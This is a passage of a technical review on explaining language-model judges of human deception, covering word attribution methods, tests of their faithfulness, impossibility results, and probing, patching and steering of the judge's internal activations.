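Some cues don't belong to any single word. Vagueness, for example, can be spread across a statement. Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar example of a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone. LIME can't explain that label by hiding patches of the picture, because every patch is sepia.

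Deletion can even give a phrase the wrong sign. The vague witness said that she got home "in the evening". Suppose that deleting this phrase raises the log-odds of deception from 1.4 to 1.7, because her account now contains no time at all. The phrase then scores −0.3, as if it had helped her. If the researcher instead replaces it with "at ten past six", the log-odds fall to 0.8 and the phrase scores 0.6. Each score is correct for its own baseline, but only the comparison with a precise time measures the effect of vagueness. Deletion can't make that comparison, because the precise time isn't in the text.

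A contradiction depends on two phrases together. If a witness says that she was alone all evening and later mentions that her sister cooked dinner, removing either remark removes the contradiction. Suppose the contradiction raises the log-odds by 1.0 and neither remark has any other effect. Leave-one-out gives each remark a score of 1.0, and Shapley values give each 0.5. Neither set of scores shows that the remarks are suspicious only together. To find that out, the researcher has to run the judge with both remarks, with each one alone and with neither, then calculate the interaction, as in the original witness example.

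Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar problem with absent signals. They scored features of the internal activations of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, while it classified sentiment. When they inserted a word with a known sentiment, attribution identified the affected features with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted such a word, the AUROC was only 0.520. The study didn't test word scores or deception, but attribution could have the same difficulty with a judge that labels statements deceptive because they leave things out.

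### Which output of a generative judge to score

A classifier has one output to explain, but a generative judge writes a label and often a reason, so the researcher has to choose which to explain. To explain the verdict, the natural choice is the log-odds of the label. The researcher changes only the statement and keeps the instructions and the question fixed, because otherwise the method might attribute much of the effect to the word "lying" in the question.

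She can also score the text of the reason, by measuring how likely the judge is to write it:

ln P(reason) = sum over its tokens of ln P(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

Scoring a statement's words by their effect on the judge's written explanation shows why the judge wrote that explanation, not why it reached its verdict. For example, deleting "in the evening" might make the judge more likely to write "she is vague about times" without changing the log-odds of "deceptive". When the judge reasons before giving its label, deleting words but keeping the original reasoning measures only the words' direct effects on the label. Letting the judge reason again also captures their indirect effects through the reasoning, but the scores then vary from run to run.

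The output to explain can also be a probability that the judge states in words, such as "80% likely to be lying". *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) applied SHAP to stated probabilities about loans. A model's stated probability may differ from the probability it assigns to the label, so a word's score for one may not explain the other.

Random outputs cause a further problem for Shapley values, whose guarantees assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show that for language models, some ways of computing the values keep these guarantees and others don't. If the researcher has to estimate log-odds by counting labels, errors in those estimates also carry over to the scores.

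### LIME on a trained deception detector

Researchers have mostly applied these methods to fine-tuned classifiers. In *Explainable Verbal Deception Detection using Transformers*, Ilias, Soldner and Kleinberg (2022) trained several detectors based on BERT on 1,640 statements about plans for the coming week. Truthful participants described something they intended to do, and the others described an activity borrowed from a truthful participant. Each person also explained why readers should believe them. The best detector compared the two answers and was right 70.6% of the time, against 68.5% for an earlier classifier that used LIWC word counts and 50.2% for people.

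Ilias and colleagues ran LIME with 5,000 samples and showed the results for four statements, one for each combination of true label and verdict. In the truthful statement that the detector classified correctly, LIME scored words about leisure and home as evidence for "truthful" and personal pronouns as evidence for "deceptive". In the truthful statement that the detector wrongly called deceptive, LIME scored "congratulate", "accomplishment", "graduated" and the exclamation marks as evidence for "deceptive".

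Ilias and colleagues also correlated LIWC categories with the true labels in the whole collection. Pronouns, apostrophes and words about the past were more common in lies, while words about food, leisure and the future were more common in truthful statements. LIME's scores mostly matched this pattern. The researchers attribute the detector's errors to truthful statements that contain words typical of lies, and to lies that contain words typical of truthful statements.

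This is a reasonable hypothesis, but four statements can't establish it. The correlations measure how strongly each category is associated with deception, so they don't show that the detector used these categories. Nearly every personal statement contains pronouns, and a few examples can't show whether the detector usually treats them as signs of deception. A stronger test would average LIME's scores for each category over all 1,640 statements. Ilias and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's simple formula may work differently from the detector it imitates.

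In earlier work on statements from Italian courts, Fornaciari and colleagues used a related method that removes a phrase while varying the words around it. They concluded that the deceptive statements contained more negations and were less assertive.

### People shown highlighted words

Other experiments showed attributions to people and measured what those people could do with them. These experiments all used trained classifiers and the same 1,600 hotel reviews as Miah and colleagues.

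Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine reviews from fake ones. Their classifier gave each word a fixed weight and was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Participants without help were right 51.1% of the time. Highlighting the ten words with the largest weights, without showing whether each word counted toward "genuine" or "fake", helped only slightly. Showing the classifier's verdict raised accuracy to 61.9%, and adding the highlights to the verdict raised it to 72.5%.

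The highlights may have worked mainly by persuading people to agree with the classifier. With the verdict and highlights, participants followed the classifier in 78.7% of cases. If they had done so regardless of whether it was right, their accuracy would have been

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 ≈ 0.71

which is almost as high as the observed 72.5%. Highlighting random words also made people follow the classifier more than showing the verdict alone did, and they then agreed with it in 73.4% of cases. An improvement in people's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they understood which cues the classifier used.

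Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, added short tutorials and coloured the words by direction, red for deceptive and green for genuine. Highlights without a direction were no better than none, but coloured highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the model's verdict made no significant difference, perhaps because people could guess it from the colours. In a smaller in-person study, all 12 participants who saw highlighted examples were confused about why the words mattered. "Chicago", for instance, counted as deceptive, probably because people who imagine a stay name the city instead of particular places in it. Lai and colleagues also found that LIME highlights for BERT helped people more than attention highlights did. But only the LIME highlights indicated direction, so the comparison doesn't show that LIME identified better words.

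*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly whether people learned what a classifier responds to. Its 173 participants guessed how the classifier would label each review, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience it described. They could see the effect of every edit. Most groups also saw highlighted words in the 20 training reviews, but no group saw them in the 10 test reviews.

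Some groups saw scores from a *student model*, a simple word-weight classifier that the researchers trained to copy BERT's verdicts on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. It matched BERT 88.2% of the time. The table gives the results for BERT.

| Shown during training | Correct guesses of BERT's verdict | Drop in BERT's confidence at test | Verdicts reversed at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
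| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Student model's word weights | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| Word weights and a list of 40 cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing the verdict. At test, only the group given the cue list was clearly better at editing than the group without explanations. But while the integrated gradients highlights were visible, people's edits lowered BERT's confidence by 16.5 points, compared with 10.7 without explanations.

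LIME and integrated gradients explain one review at a time, and a word that matters in one review may not matter in the next. The cue list described BERT's behaviour across thousands of reviews, so people could use it on new ones. With LIME, participants also had to notice and remember patterns, so the poor results don't prove that its scores were wrong. Even a simple classifier's word weights, which describe it exactly, didn't make people significantly better at predicting its outputs.

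### Prompted judges

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that applied any of these methods to a prompted language model judging deception. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) cites the closest work found, a study that used SHAP and integrated gradients with Llama, Orca, Falcon and Mistral models to detect misinformation. A model can detect misinformation by checking facts, so its attribution scores may not carry over to judgments of honesty.

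One likely reason for the gap is that SHAP requires so many runs of the model. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), which concerns financial data, says that researchers have made little use of SHAP on language models for this reason. Scoring cues instead of words largely removes this obstacle. Four cues, each present or absent, have only 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so a researcher can write one version of a statement for each combination and compute exact Shapley values from the 16 verdicts. The cues can include vagueness and missing detail, because she writes the more specific versions herself.

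## How can attribution scores be checked against the judge?

Attribution methods often disagree about the same verdict, so a researcher needs a way to tell which scores describe the judge accurately. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a BERT classifier of film reviews. In one sentence, a gradient-based method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A researcher who suspected that the classifier relied on famous names could find evidence for or against the idea, depending on the method.

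The studies below tested models that classify sentiment, toxic comments, news and similar material, not judges of deception. So their checks are safer to apply to a deception judge than their numerical results.

### Highlights that look right

The quickest check is to see whether the highlighted words make sense, but this measures only how plausible the explanation is. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that supported the right answer. DeYoung and colleagues point out that an attribution method can highlight these passages even if the model didn't rely on them.

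One task was to read a medical article and decide how a treatment had affected an outcome. Attention weights matched the passages that readers had marked as evidence far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect). But deleting the words with the largest attention weights changed the model's output no more than deleting random words did. The model was also poor at the task, so the readers may have marked evidence that it had never learned to use.

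Comparing scores with a theory of lying, such as reality monitoring, has the same weakness. A program that highlighted every vague phrase would match that theory well without running the judge. A faithful explanation can also disagree with the theory, as it would for the classifier that relied on a missing full stop.

A better quick check is to run the attribution method on a copy of the judge with random weights. If the scores stay the same, they can't reflect anything the judge learned. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) cites earlier evidence that a model with random weights can receive the same scores as a trained one.

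### Deleting the highlighted words

DeYoung and colleagues propose two measures that do involve the judge:

comprehensiveness = P(verdict, given the full text) − P(verdict, given the text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = P(verdict, given the full text) − P(verdict, given only the highlighted words)

Removing the words that a good explanation identifies weakens the judge's verdict (high comprehensiveness), while keeping only those words nearly reproduces it (low sufficiency).

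Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.80 that the burglary witness is deceptive, and a method picks vagueness as the reason. Removing the vagueness lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. Removing the hesitation but keeping the vagueness lowers it to 0.55, so sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. For a method that picks hesitation, comprehensiveness is 0.25 and sufficiency is 0.45. Vagueness is the better explanation on both measures, because higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

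With only two cues, the two measures give the same information, but they can give different information when cues repeat. Suppose the witness says "um" three times and a single "um" has the full effect of hesitation. A method that highlights her vagueness and one "um" has a comprehensiveness of 0.45, the same as for vagueness alone, because removing the highlighted words leaves the other two "um"s. Its sufficiency improves from 0.25 to 0, because the vagueness and one "um" are enough to produce the full 0.80.

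When an attribution method scores every word, a researcher has to decide how many of the top-scoring words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. The table shows their results for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews.

| Source of the scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
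|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME agreed with people hardly more than random numbers did, yet it did best on both deletion measures. This may be partly because LIME also computes its scores by deleting words. The test favors leave-one-out even more. When each method may pick only one word, leave-one-out by definition picks the word with the highest comprehensiveness, provided leave-one-out and comprehensiveness use the same scale. Crothers and colleagues similarly worry that another test, which changes features one at a time, may only validate one explanation with another.

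A deletion test can show that the highlighted words together affected the verdict, and did so more than random words would have. It doesn't check the scores themselves. LIME gave vagueness a score of 1.8 and Shapley values gave it 1.6, but any method that ranks vagueness first gets the same deletion result of 0.45.

### Text unlike anything the judge has seen

The main objection to deletion tests is that deleting words leaves text no person would write. A classifier has not been trained on such text, so its output may change for reasons unrelated to the missing words.

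Crothers and colleagues tested this with BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. They masked words with a placeholder, starting with those that integrated gradients scored highest, until the verdict changed. In one example, a classifier was about 99% sure that "The beautiful images and solemn words" was positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered its confidence to 72%, but masking everything except "words" brought it back up to 95%.

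The two classifiers also behaved very differently on Wikipedia comments, although they were about equally good at recognising toxic ones. RoBERTa's verdict never changed for 86% of the comments, however many words were removed, compared with 9% for BERT. On a measure that gives higher scores for earlier changes, BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8. But about 91% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it an insult, so RoBERTa was mostly right not to change its verdict. The difference in scores therefore does not show that integrated gradients explained BERT almost three times as well.

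A judge with a strong truth bias would cause the same problem, because deleting words would seldom reverse its "truthful" verdicts, whichever words the method highlights. Recording log-odds helps, but a statement with words missing may still get unusual log-odds.

Crothers and colleagues also found that masking moved the classifiers' internal representations away from those of ordinary text. In short film reviews, masking two words was enough to move them far outside the usual range. They infer that this shift causes the erratic verdicts, which is plausible, though they didn't test it directly.

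Deletion tests can still be useful for comparing explanations of the same model, because the model's oddities affect every method and deleting random words shows how much damage deletion does by itself. The comparison may still be unfair, though, because one method's deletions may break the grammar more than another's. A method that highlights verbs, for instance, would leave stranger text than one that highlights adjectives.

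Another solution, which Hooker and colleagues developed for images, is to retrain the model on texts with the highlighted words removed. The new model has been trained on texts with gaps, so any loss of accuracy comes from the missing information. But this tests a different judge. Suppose the original judge relied on hesitation, and hesitant liars in the training data are also vague. The retrained judge can use vagueness instead and lose no accuracy, which would make a correct explanation of the original look wrong. Retraining also usually isn't possible for a prompted judge.

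The best answer to this objection is to replace the words instead of deleting them. The values of 0.45 and 0.25 for the witness come from complete, fluent rewrites, so the objection hardly applies to them. Rewriting takes more work than deleting words, and each rewrite needs its own placebo.

### Planting a cue

With deletion tests, researchers have to infer from the judge's behaviour which words mattered. Bastings and colleagues instead trained classifiers to depend on words they had chosen, then checked whether each attribution method found those words.

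They invented new words and inserted them into copies of real texts, with labels that depended only on the invented words. They tried three kinds of cue:

- a single word that decides the label
- a word that decides the label only if a second word is also present
- two words whose order decides the label

The copies made each dataset 20% larger. A classifier trained on the enlarged dataset was almost 100% accurate on new texts that contained the cue, while one trained on the original data was only 50% accurate on them. The first classifier must have used the planted words, because nothing else in the texts predicted the label.

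The table shows results for long film reviews. Each number is the share of planted words that the method ranked at the top, where the top is one word for the first kind of cue and two words for the others. Gradient size is the length of a word's gradient vector, which ignores which label the word favours.

| Method | BERT: single word | BERT: second word needed | BERT: word order | Recurrent network: single word | Recurrent network: second word needed | Recurrent network: word order |
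|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The simplest method did best on BERT but found only about half of the two-word cues in the recurrent network. Integrated gradients with the usual baseline of zeros often missed even a single decisive word in BERT. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, but changing the baseline raised the result from 0.59 to 0.99. A researcher therefore has to test her exact settings on the kind of model she plans to explain.

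Bastings and colleagues knew the right answer in advance, but only for an artificial cue. The planted cue determines the label whenever it is present, whereas a natural cue such as vagueness is spread over many words and only shifts the log-odds. A method that misses a planted word is unlikely to be reliable on subtler cues, and even one that finds it may miss them. Bastings and colleagues also trained each classifier only once and tested no generative models.

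For a prompted judge, a researcher could plant a cue in the instructions, such as a rule that anyone who mentions a bicycle is lying. She would first edit statements to confirm that adding a mention of a bicycle changes the verdict, then check that the attribution method gives "bicycle" the highest score. The judge may process a rule in its instructions differently from cues it uses without being told to, so this test too would cover only one kind of cue.

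### A model with known weights

Another way to check attribution scores is to compute them for a model simple enough that its weights show how it uses each feature. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text* (2022), Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers trained a logistic regression to tell articles by reliable news outlets from articles by unreliable ones, with a weight for each of 30,000 words and short phrases. They then ranked these features by the average size of their SHAP scores and compared the ranking with the weights.

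The rankings by SHAP and by weight never agreed closely. The overlap peaked at 10 of the top 17 features and settled between 35% and 40% for longer lists. SHAP's top 50 left out several news outlet names with large weights, such as Breitbart and CNN. It included many function words, such as "the", which ranked 6,557th by weight. Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP might not be suitable for text.

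But much of this gap is to be expected. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is

score = weight × (value in this text − average value)

Suppose an outlet's name has a weight of 4 and appears in 1% of articles, while a common word has a weight of 0.3 and appears in half of them. Counting presence as 1 and absence as 0, the average size of the name's SHAP score is 4 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.08. For the common word it is 0.3 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The common word therefore ranks higher over the whole collection, even though the name scores almost 4 in an article that contains it. The rankings differ because a weight measures how much a feature matters when it appears, while the average score also depends on how often it appears.

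The formula also explains a result that Bašić and colleagues call impossible. The same word counted towards "reliable" in one article and "unreliable" in another because a word's score changes sign when the word is rarer than average in a text. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against SHAP, but it shows that averaging scores over a collection can hide a rare cue that decides individual verdicts. A transparent judge is most useful for checking that the software applies its formula correctly.

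### Agreement among methods

Similar scores from several attribution methods don't prove that the methods have found the real causes. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this inference with features inside GPT-2 Small. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

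To measure causal effects, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifted. With a probe that could combine features, the three methods' rankings of 116 features correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and not significant.

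The three methods gave identical scores for a linear probe because their formulas become the same in that case. Those scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the effects. Methods can therefore agree because they share the same mathematics, in which case their agreement isn't independent evidence.

The attribution methods may be accurate despite the weak match, because they explained the probe while the interventions measured GPT-2's next-word predictions. SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail this test if the probe relied on features that GPT-2 doesn't use for those predictions. A cleaner test would measure the interventions' effect on the same output that the methods explain, such as a judge's log-odds of "deceptive".

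In the test with known sentiment words, the methods recovered insertions far better than deletions, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each too slightly to detect.

Averaging attribution scores over many sentences made them a worse guide to the direction of a feature's effect but, in the nonlinear probe, a better guide to its size. Among the features active in a sentence, scores computed for that sentence had a weak positive correlation with the direction of the effects (0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the nonlinear one), while averaged scores had a negative correlation (−0.31 and −0.44). For the size of the effects in the nonlinear probe, the correlation was 0.37 for averaged scores and 0.08 for single-sentence scores. A researcher who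 averages a cue's scores over many statements should therefore check separately whether the cue made each verdict more or less likely to be "deceptive".

### What the scores cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

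The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and wants to know how the output would respond to a change in one feature near its present value. For any rule she uses to decide between two possible behaviours,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the rule detects the behaviour in models that have it, and specificity is how often it correctly rules the behaviour out in models that don't. Both are measured for the worst case among all possible models. In that case, a rule based on the scores is not guaranteed to do better than a coin flip.

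An invented example shows why. A witness's statement contains "um" three times, and the baseline has none. The table shows the log-odds that two judges assign to "deceptive". The judges differ only in how they respond to hesitation.

| Number of "um"s | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

If hesitation is the only feature, completeness requires its score to be 1.2 for both judges, even though one fewer "um" would help the witness with judge A and hurt her with judge B. The proof uses the same idea by pairing any model with another that does the opposite near the feature's present value but differs elsewhere so that the feature's score is the same for both.

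The theorem depends on two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously, and part of the baseline must lie outside the range in question. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. Second, the possible models must include sufficiently flexible functions, as neural networks do. If the researcher knew that the judge was linear, she could learn what she wants to know from the scores.

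These assumptions limit what the theorem implies for witness statements. A word that is either present or absent has no nearby values, and we can test its effect directly by removing it. The theorem matters more for graded cues, such as the amount of hesitation or detail. It also doesn't establish that real judges behave like judge B. To see how real models behave, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but ran no tests on text. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

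Other impossibility results concern cues that occur together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attribution fails even for very simple functions of a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring the group as a whole. Group scores would suit a cue made up of two remarks that contradict each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) covers retraining. If two features are interchangeable in the training data, one version of a model may rely mostly on the first and the next version on the second, so no ranking of every feature can be both stable across versions and true to each one. An explanation of a fine-tuned judge of deception may therefore no longer be accurate after the judge is retrained, but the result doesn't prevent a researcher from explaining one fixed judge.

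Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Suppose that its output can change at most L times as fast as a feature, and the researcher wants to detect any effect of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. With n random trials, the chance of detecting it is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance. Checking ten features in combination to a similar standard takes about 20,000 trials. Nobody knows L for a language model judge, so these guarantees don't transfer, but checking cues in combination still takes far more trials than checking one alone. A researcher can write the witness's statement with zero to six "um"s and see how the judge responds from seven log-odds, while trying every combination of ten such cues would take 7¹⁰ versions, about 282 million.

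## What can be learned from a judge's internal activations?

A language model judge can represent a witness's hesitation internally without using it to reach a verdict. If the model's weights are public, a researcher can test separately whether the hesitation is represented and whether it is used. She records the judge's *activations*, the vectors it computes in each layer while reading a statement, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to detect hesitation in them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. To test whether the judge uses it, she has to change the activations while the judge runs and see whether the verdict changes.

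### Training a probe

Suppose the researcher has 1,000 statements, half of them hesitant. She runs the judge on each one and saves the vector at the verdict position, the last token before the label, from one layer. A *linear probe* then estimates

P(hesitant) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the saved vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of the products of matching numbers in w and h. Training changes w and b but not the judge. The weights also define a direction, and moving h in that direction raises the probe's confidence that the statement is hesitant.

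In Llama-3.1-8B, each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 statements, even a random one. Its accuracy therefore has to be measured on statements it wasn't trained on. Even then, a researcher who tries all 32 layers and reports the best will beat 50% by luck. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows how accurate the best probe would be by luck alone.

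A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, with little help from the model's representation of the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. In their *control task*, every word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They then calculated

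selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% accurate on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed its accuracy on the real task.

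*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a description of the labels can be, given the activations.

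When a probe is trained on the activations of a deception judge, a control has to test for whatever the probe could memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two such controls for activations taken from different positions in a model's reasoning. One gave all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the position. The other shuffled the real labels within each position. With several statements per witness, a researcher could give each witness one random label. If a probe can predict those labels for new statements by the same witnesses, it is recognising the witnesses, and its accuracy on hesitation may also come from recognising them.

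Surface features need a control of their own, because hesitant statements are usually longer. The researcher can predict each number in the vector from length, punctuation and similar features, then train the probe on what remains:

remaining activation = h − (prediction of h from the surface features)

This removes only features she has measured, and only their linear relation to the activations. It can also remove too much. If every "um" makes a statement longer, removing length also removes part of the hesitation. Adding harmless words to the fluent statements avoids that problem.

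### False, lying, hesitant or about to be accused

A probe trained on deceptive and truthful statements could be detecting any of at least four properties. The table shows how a researcher would label each one and gives a case that separates it from the others.

| Property | Source of the labels | Case that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | Independent records | An honest witness misremembers the time |
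| The speaker is lying | What the speaker believed | Pablo Ibbieta's accidentally true answer about the cemetery |
| The text is hesitant | The researcher's edits | A frightened witness tells the truth and says "um" |
| The judge is about to accuse | The same judge's log-odds | The judge disbelieves a fluent but vague witness |

Most research on truth probes concerns falsehood. Researchers train the probes on simple facts, such as which country a city is in. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested several such probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They argue that earlier work wrongly assumed that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one direction, that the researcher's labels match what the model learned in training, and that the last token of a statement contains the relevant signal.

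Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They also included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for calling true or false. Even when allowed to abstain, the older probes often confidently labelled these invented statements true or false. They also did worse on topics they weren't trained on. A new probe that examined every token and learned separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither" transferred better. Its directions for truth and falsehood weren't opposites. The new probe may partly be detecting strange names, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for missing knowledge.

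Most of what a witness says falls into the "neither" class. For example, a language model has no information about whether she got home at ten past six, so a probe that must label her statement true or false has no basis for its answer.

Hesitation and accusation are harder to separate, because one may cause the other. Suppose half the statements are hesitant, and the judge accuses 80% of the hesitant speakers and 20% of the fluent ones. A probe that detects only hesitation will predict the verdict correctly 80% of the time. Researchers can check whether a probe detects anything more by testing it on hesitant statements alone, where a probe for hesitation wouldn't distinguish the speakers the judge accuses from the others.

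Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, made this distinction for judges that scored answers from 1 to 10. They added irrelevant cues to the answers, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations distinguished answers with negative cues from the originals with an AUROC of about 0.97. Predicting whether the judge would lower its score by at least a point was harder. A linear predictor reached 0.85 on familiar benchmarks and 0.82 on three new ones, so it captured information about the judge's response. A language model given only the text scored about 0.63, but it had no training on the task, which may account for part of the difference.

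### Patching, ablation and steering

*Patching* copies activations from one run of the judge into another. Take the vague burglary witness, whose log-odds of "deceptive" were 1.4 when she hesitated and 0.2 when she spoke fluently. The researcher runs the judge on the fluent version, saves the vector at the verdict position in layer 16, and inserts it at the same layer while the judge reads the hesitant version. Suppose the log-odds fall to 0.5. The patch has then removed

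(1.4 − 0.5) / (1.4 − 0.2) = 75%

of the effect of hesitation. The rest reaches the verdict position in later layers, from other tokens. Patching the last layer would remove 100% by definition, because that vector determines the log-odds. Patching the input would remove nothing, because both prompts end with the same token. The useful information is how the effect builds up in between.

A patch at the verdict position transfers everything that differs between the two vectors. *Ablation* and *steering* can target a single direction u, scaled to length 1:

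ablation: h′ = h − (h·u)u

steering: h′ = h + αu

Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along u, while steering adds a chosen amount α of u. Researchers also use "ablation" for disabling a whole attention head or other component. A large enough change in any direction can disrupt the model, so each intervention needs a comparison with random directions or components of the same size.

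Even a successful intervention can be misleading if its direction mixes the intended cue with another one. Suppose the judge's vector has two numbers. Hesitation raises the first by 1, and vagueness raises the second by 1. The log-odds rise by 2 for each unit of the second number and don't depend on the first, so hesitation has no effect on the verdict. But hesitant witnesses are often vague, so hesitant statements might average 1 higher than other statements on the first number and 0.75 higher on the second. A simple probe uses this difference between averages as its direction, which is (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1.

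Steering one unit along the probe's direction raises the log-odds by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Ablating that direction cuts the effect of vagueness from 2.0 to 2 × (1 − 0.6²) = 1.28. Both results could be mistaken for evidence that the judge uses hesitation. Training the probe on matched pairs that differ only in hesitation would give the direction (1, 0), and steering along it would not change the log-odds, because this judge responds only to vagueness.

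Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used another control to test whether their truth directions had a specific effect. They steered the model just before the word that would make a statement true, such as the name of the right country, and measured the change in that word's probability. They then subtracted the change measured in the same way for a random continuation of equal length. The standardised difference was 0.44 for their own probe and 0.16 for a probe based on averages. Another older probe reached 0.41 even though it had transferred poorly to new topics, so a direction can affect the output without being a reliable sign of truth.

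### Removing a property altogether

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's activations and measured whether the model could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label.

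| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

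Probes could easily detect phrase boundaries, but removing that information from the model did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to establish a general pattern, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a model can encode information it doesn't need for its output.

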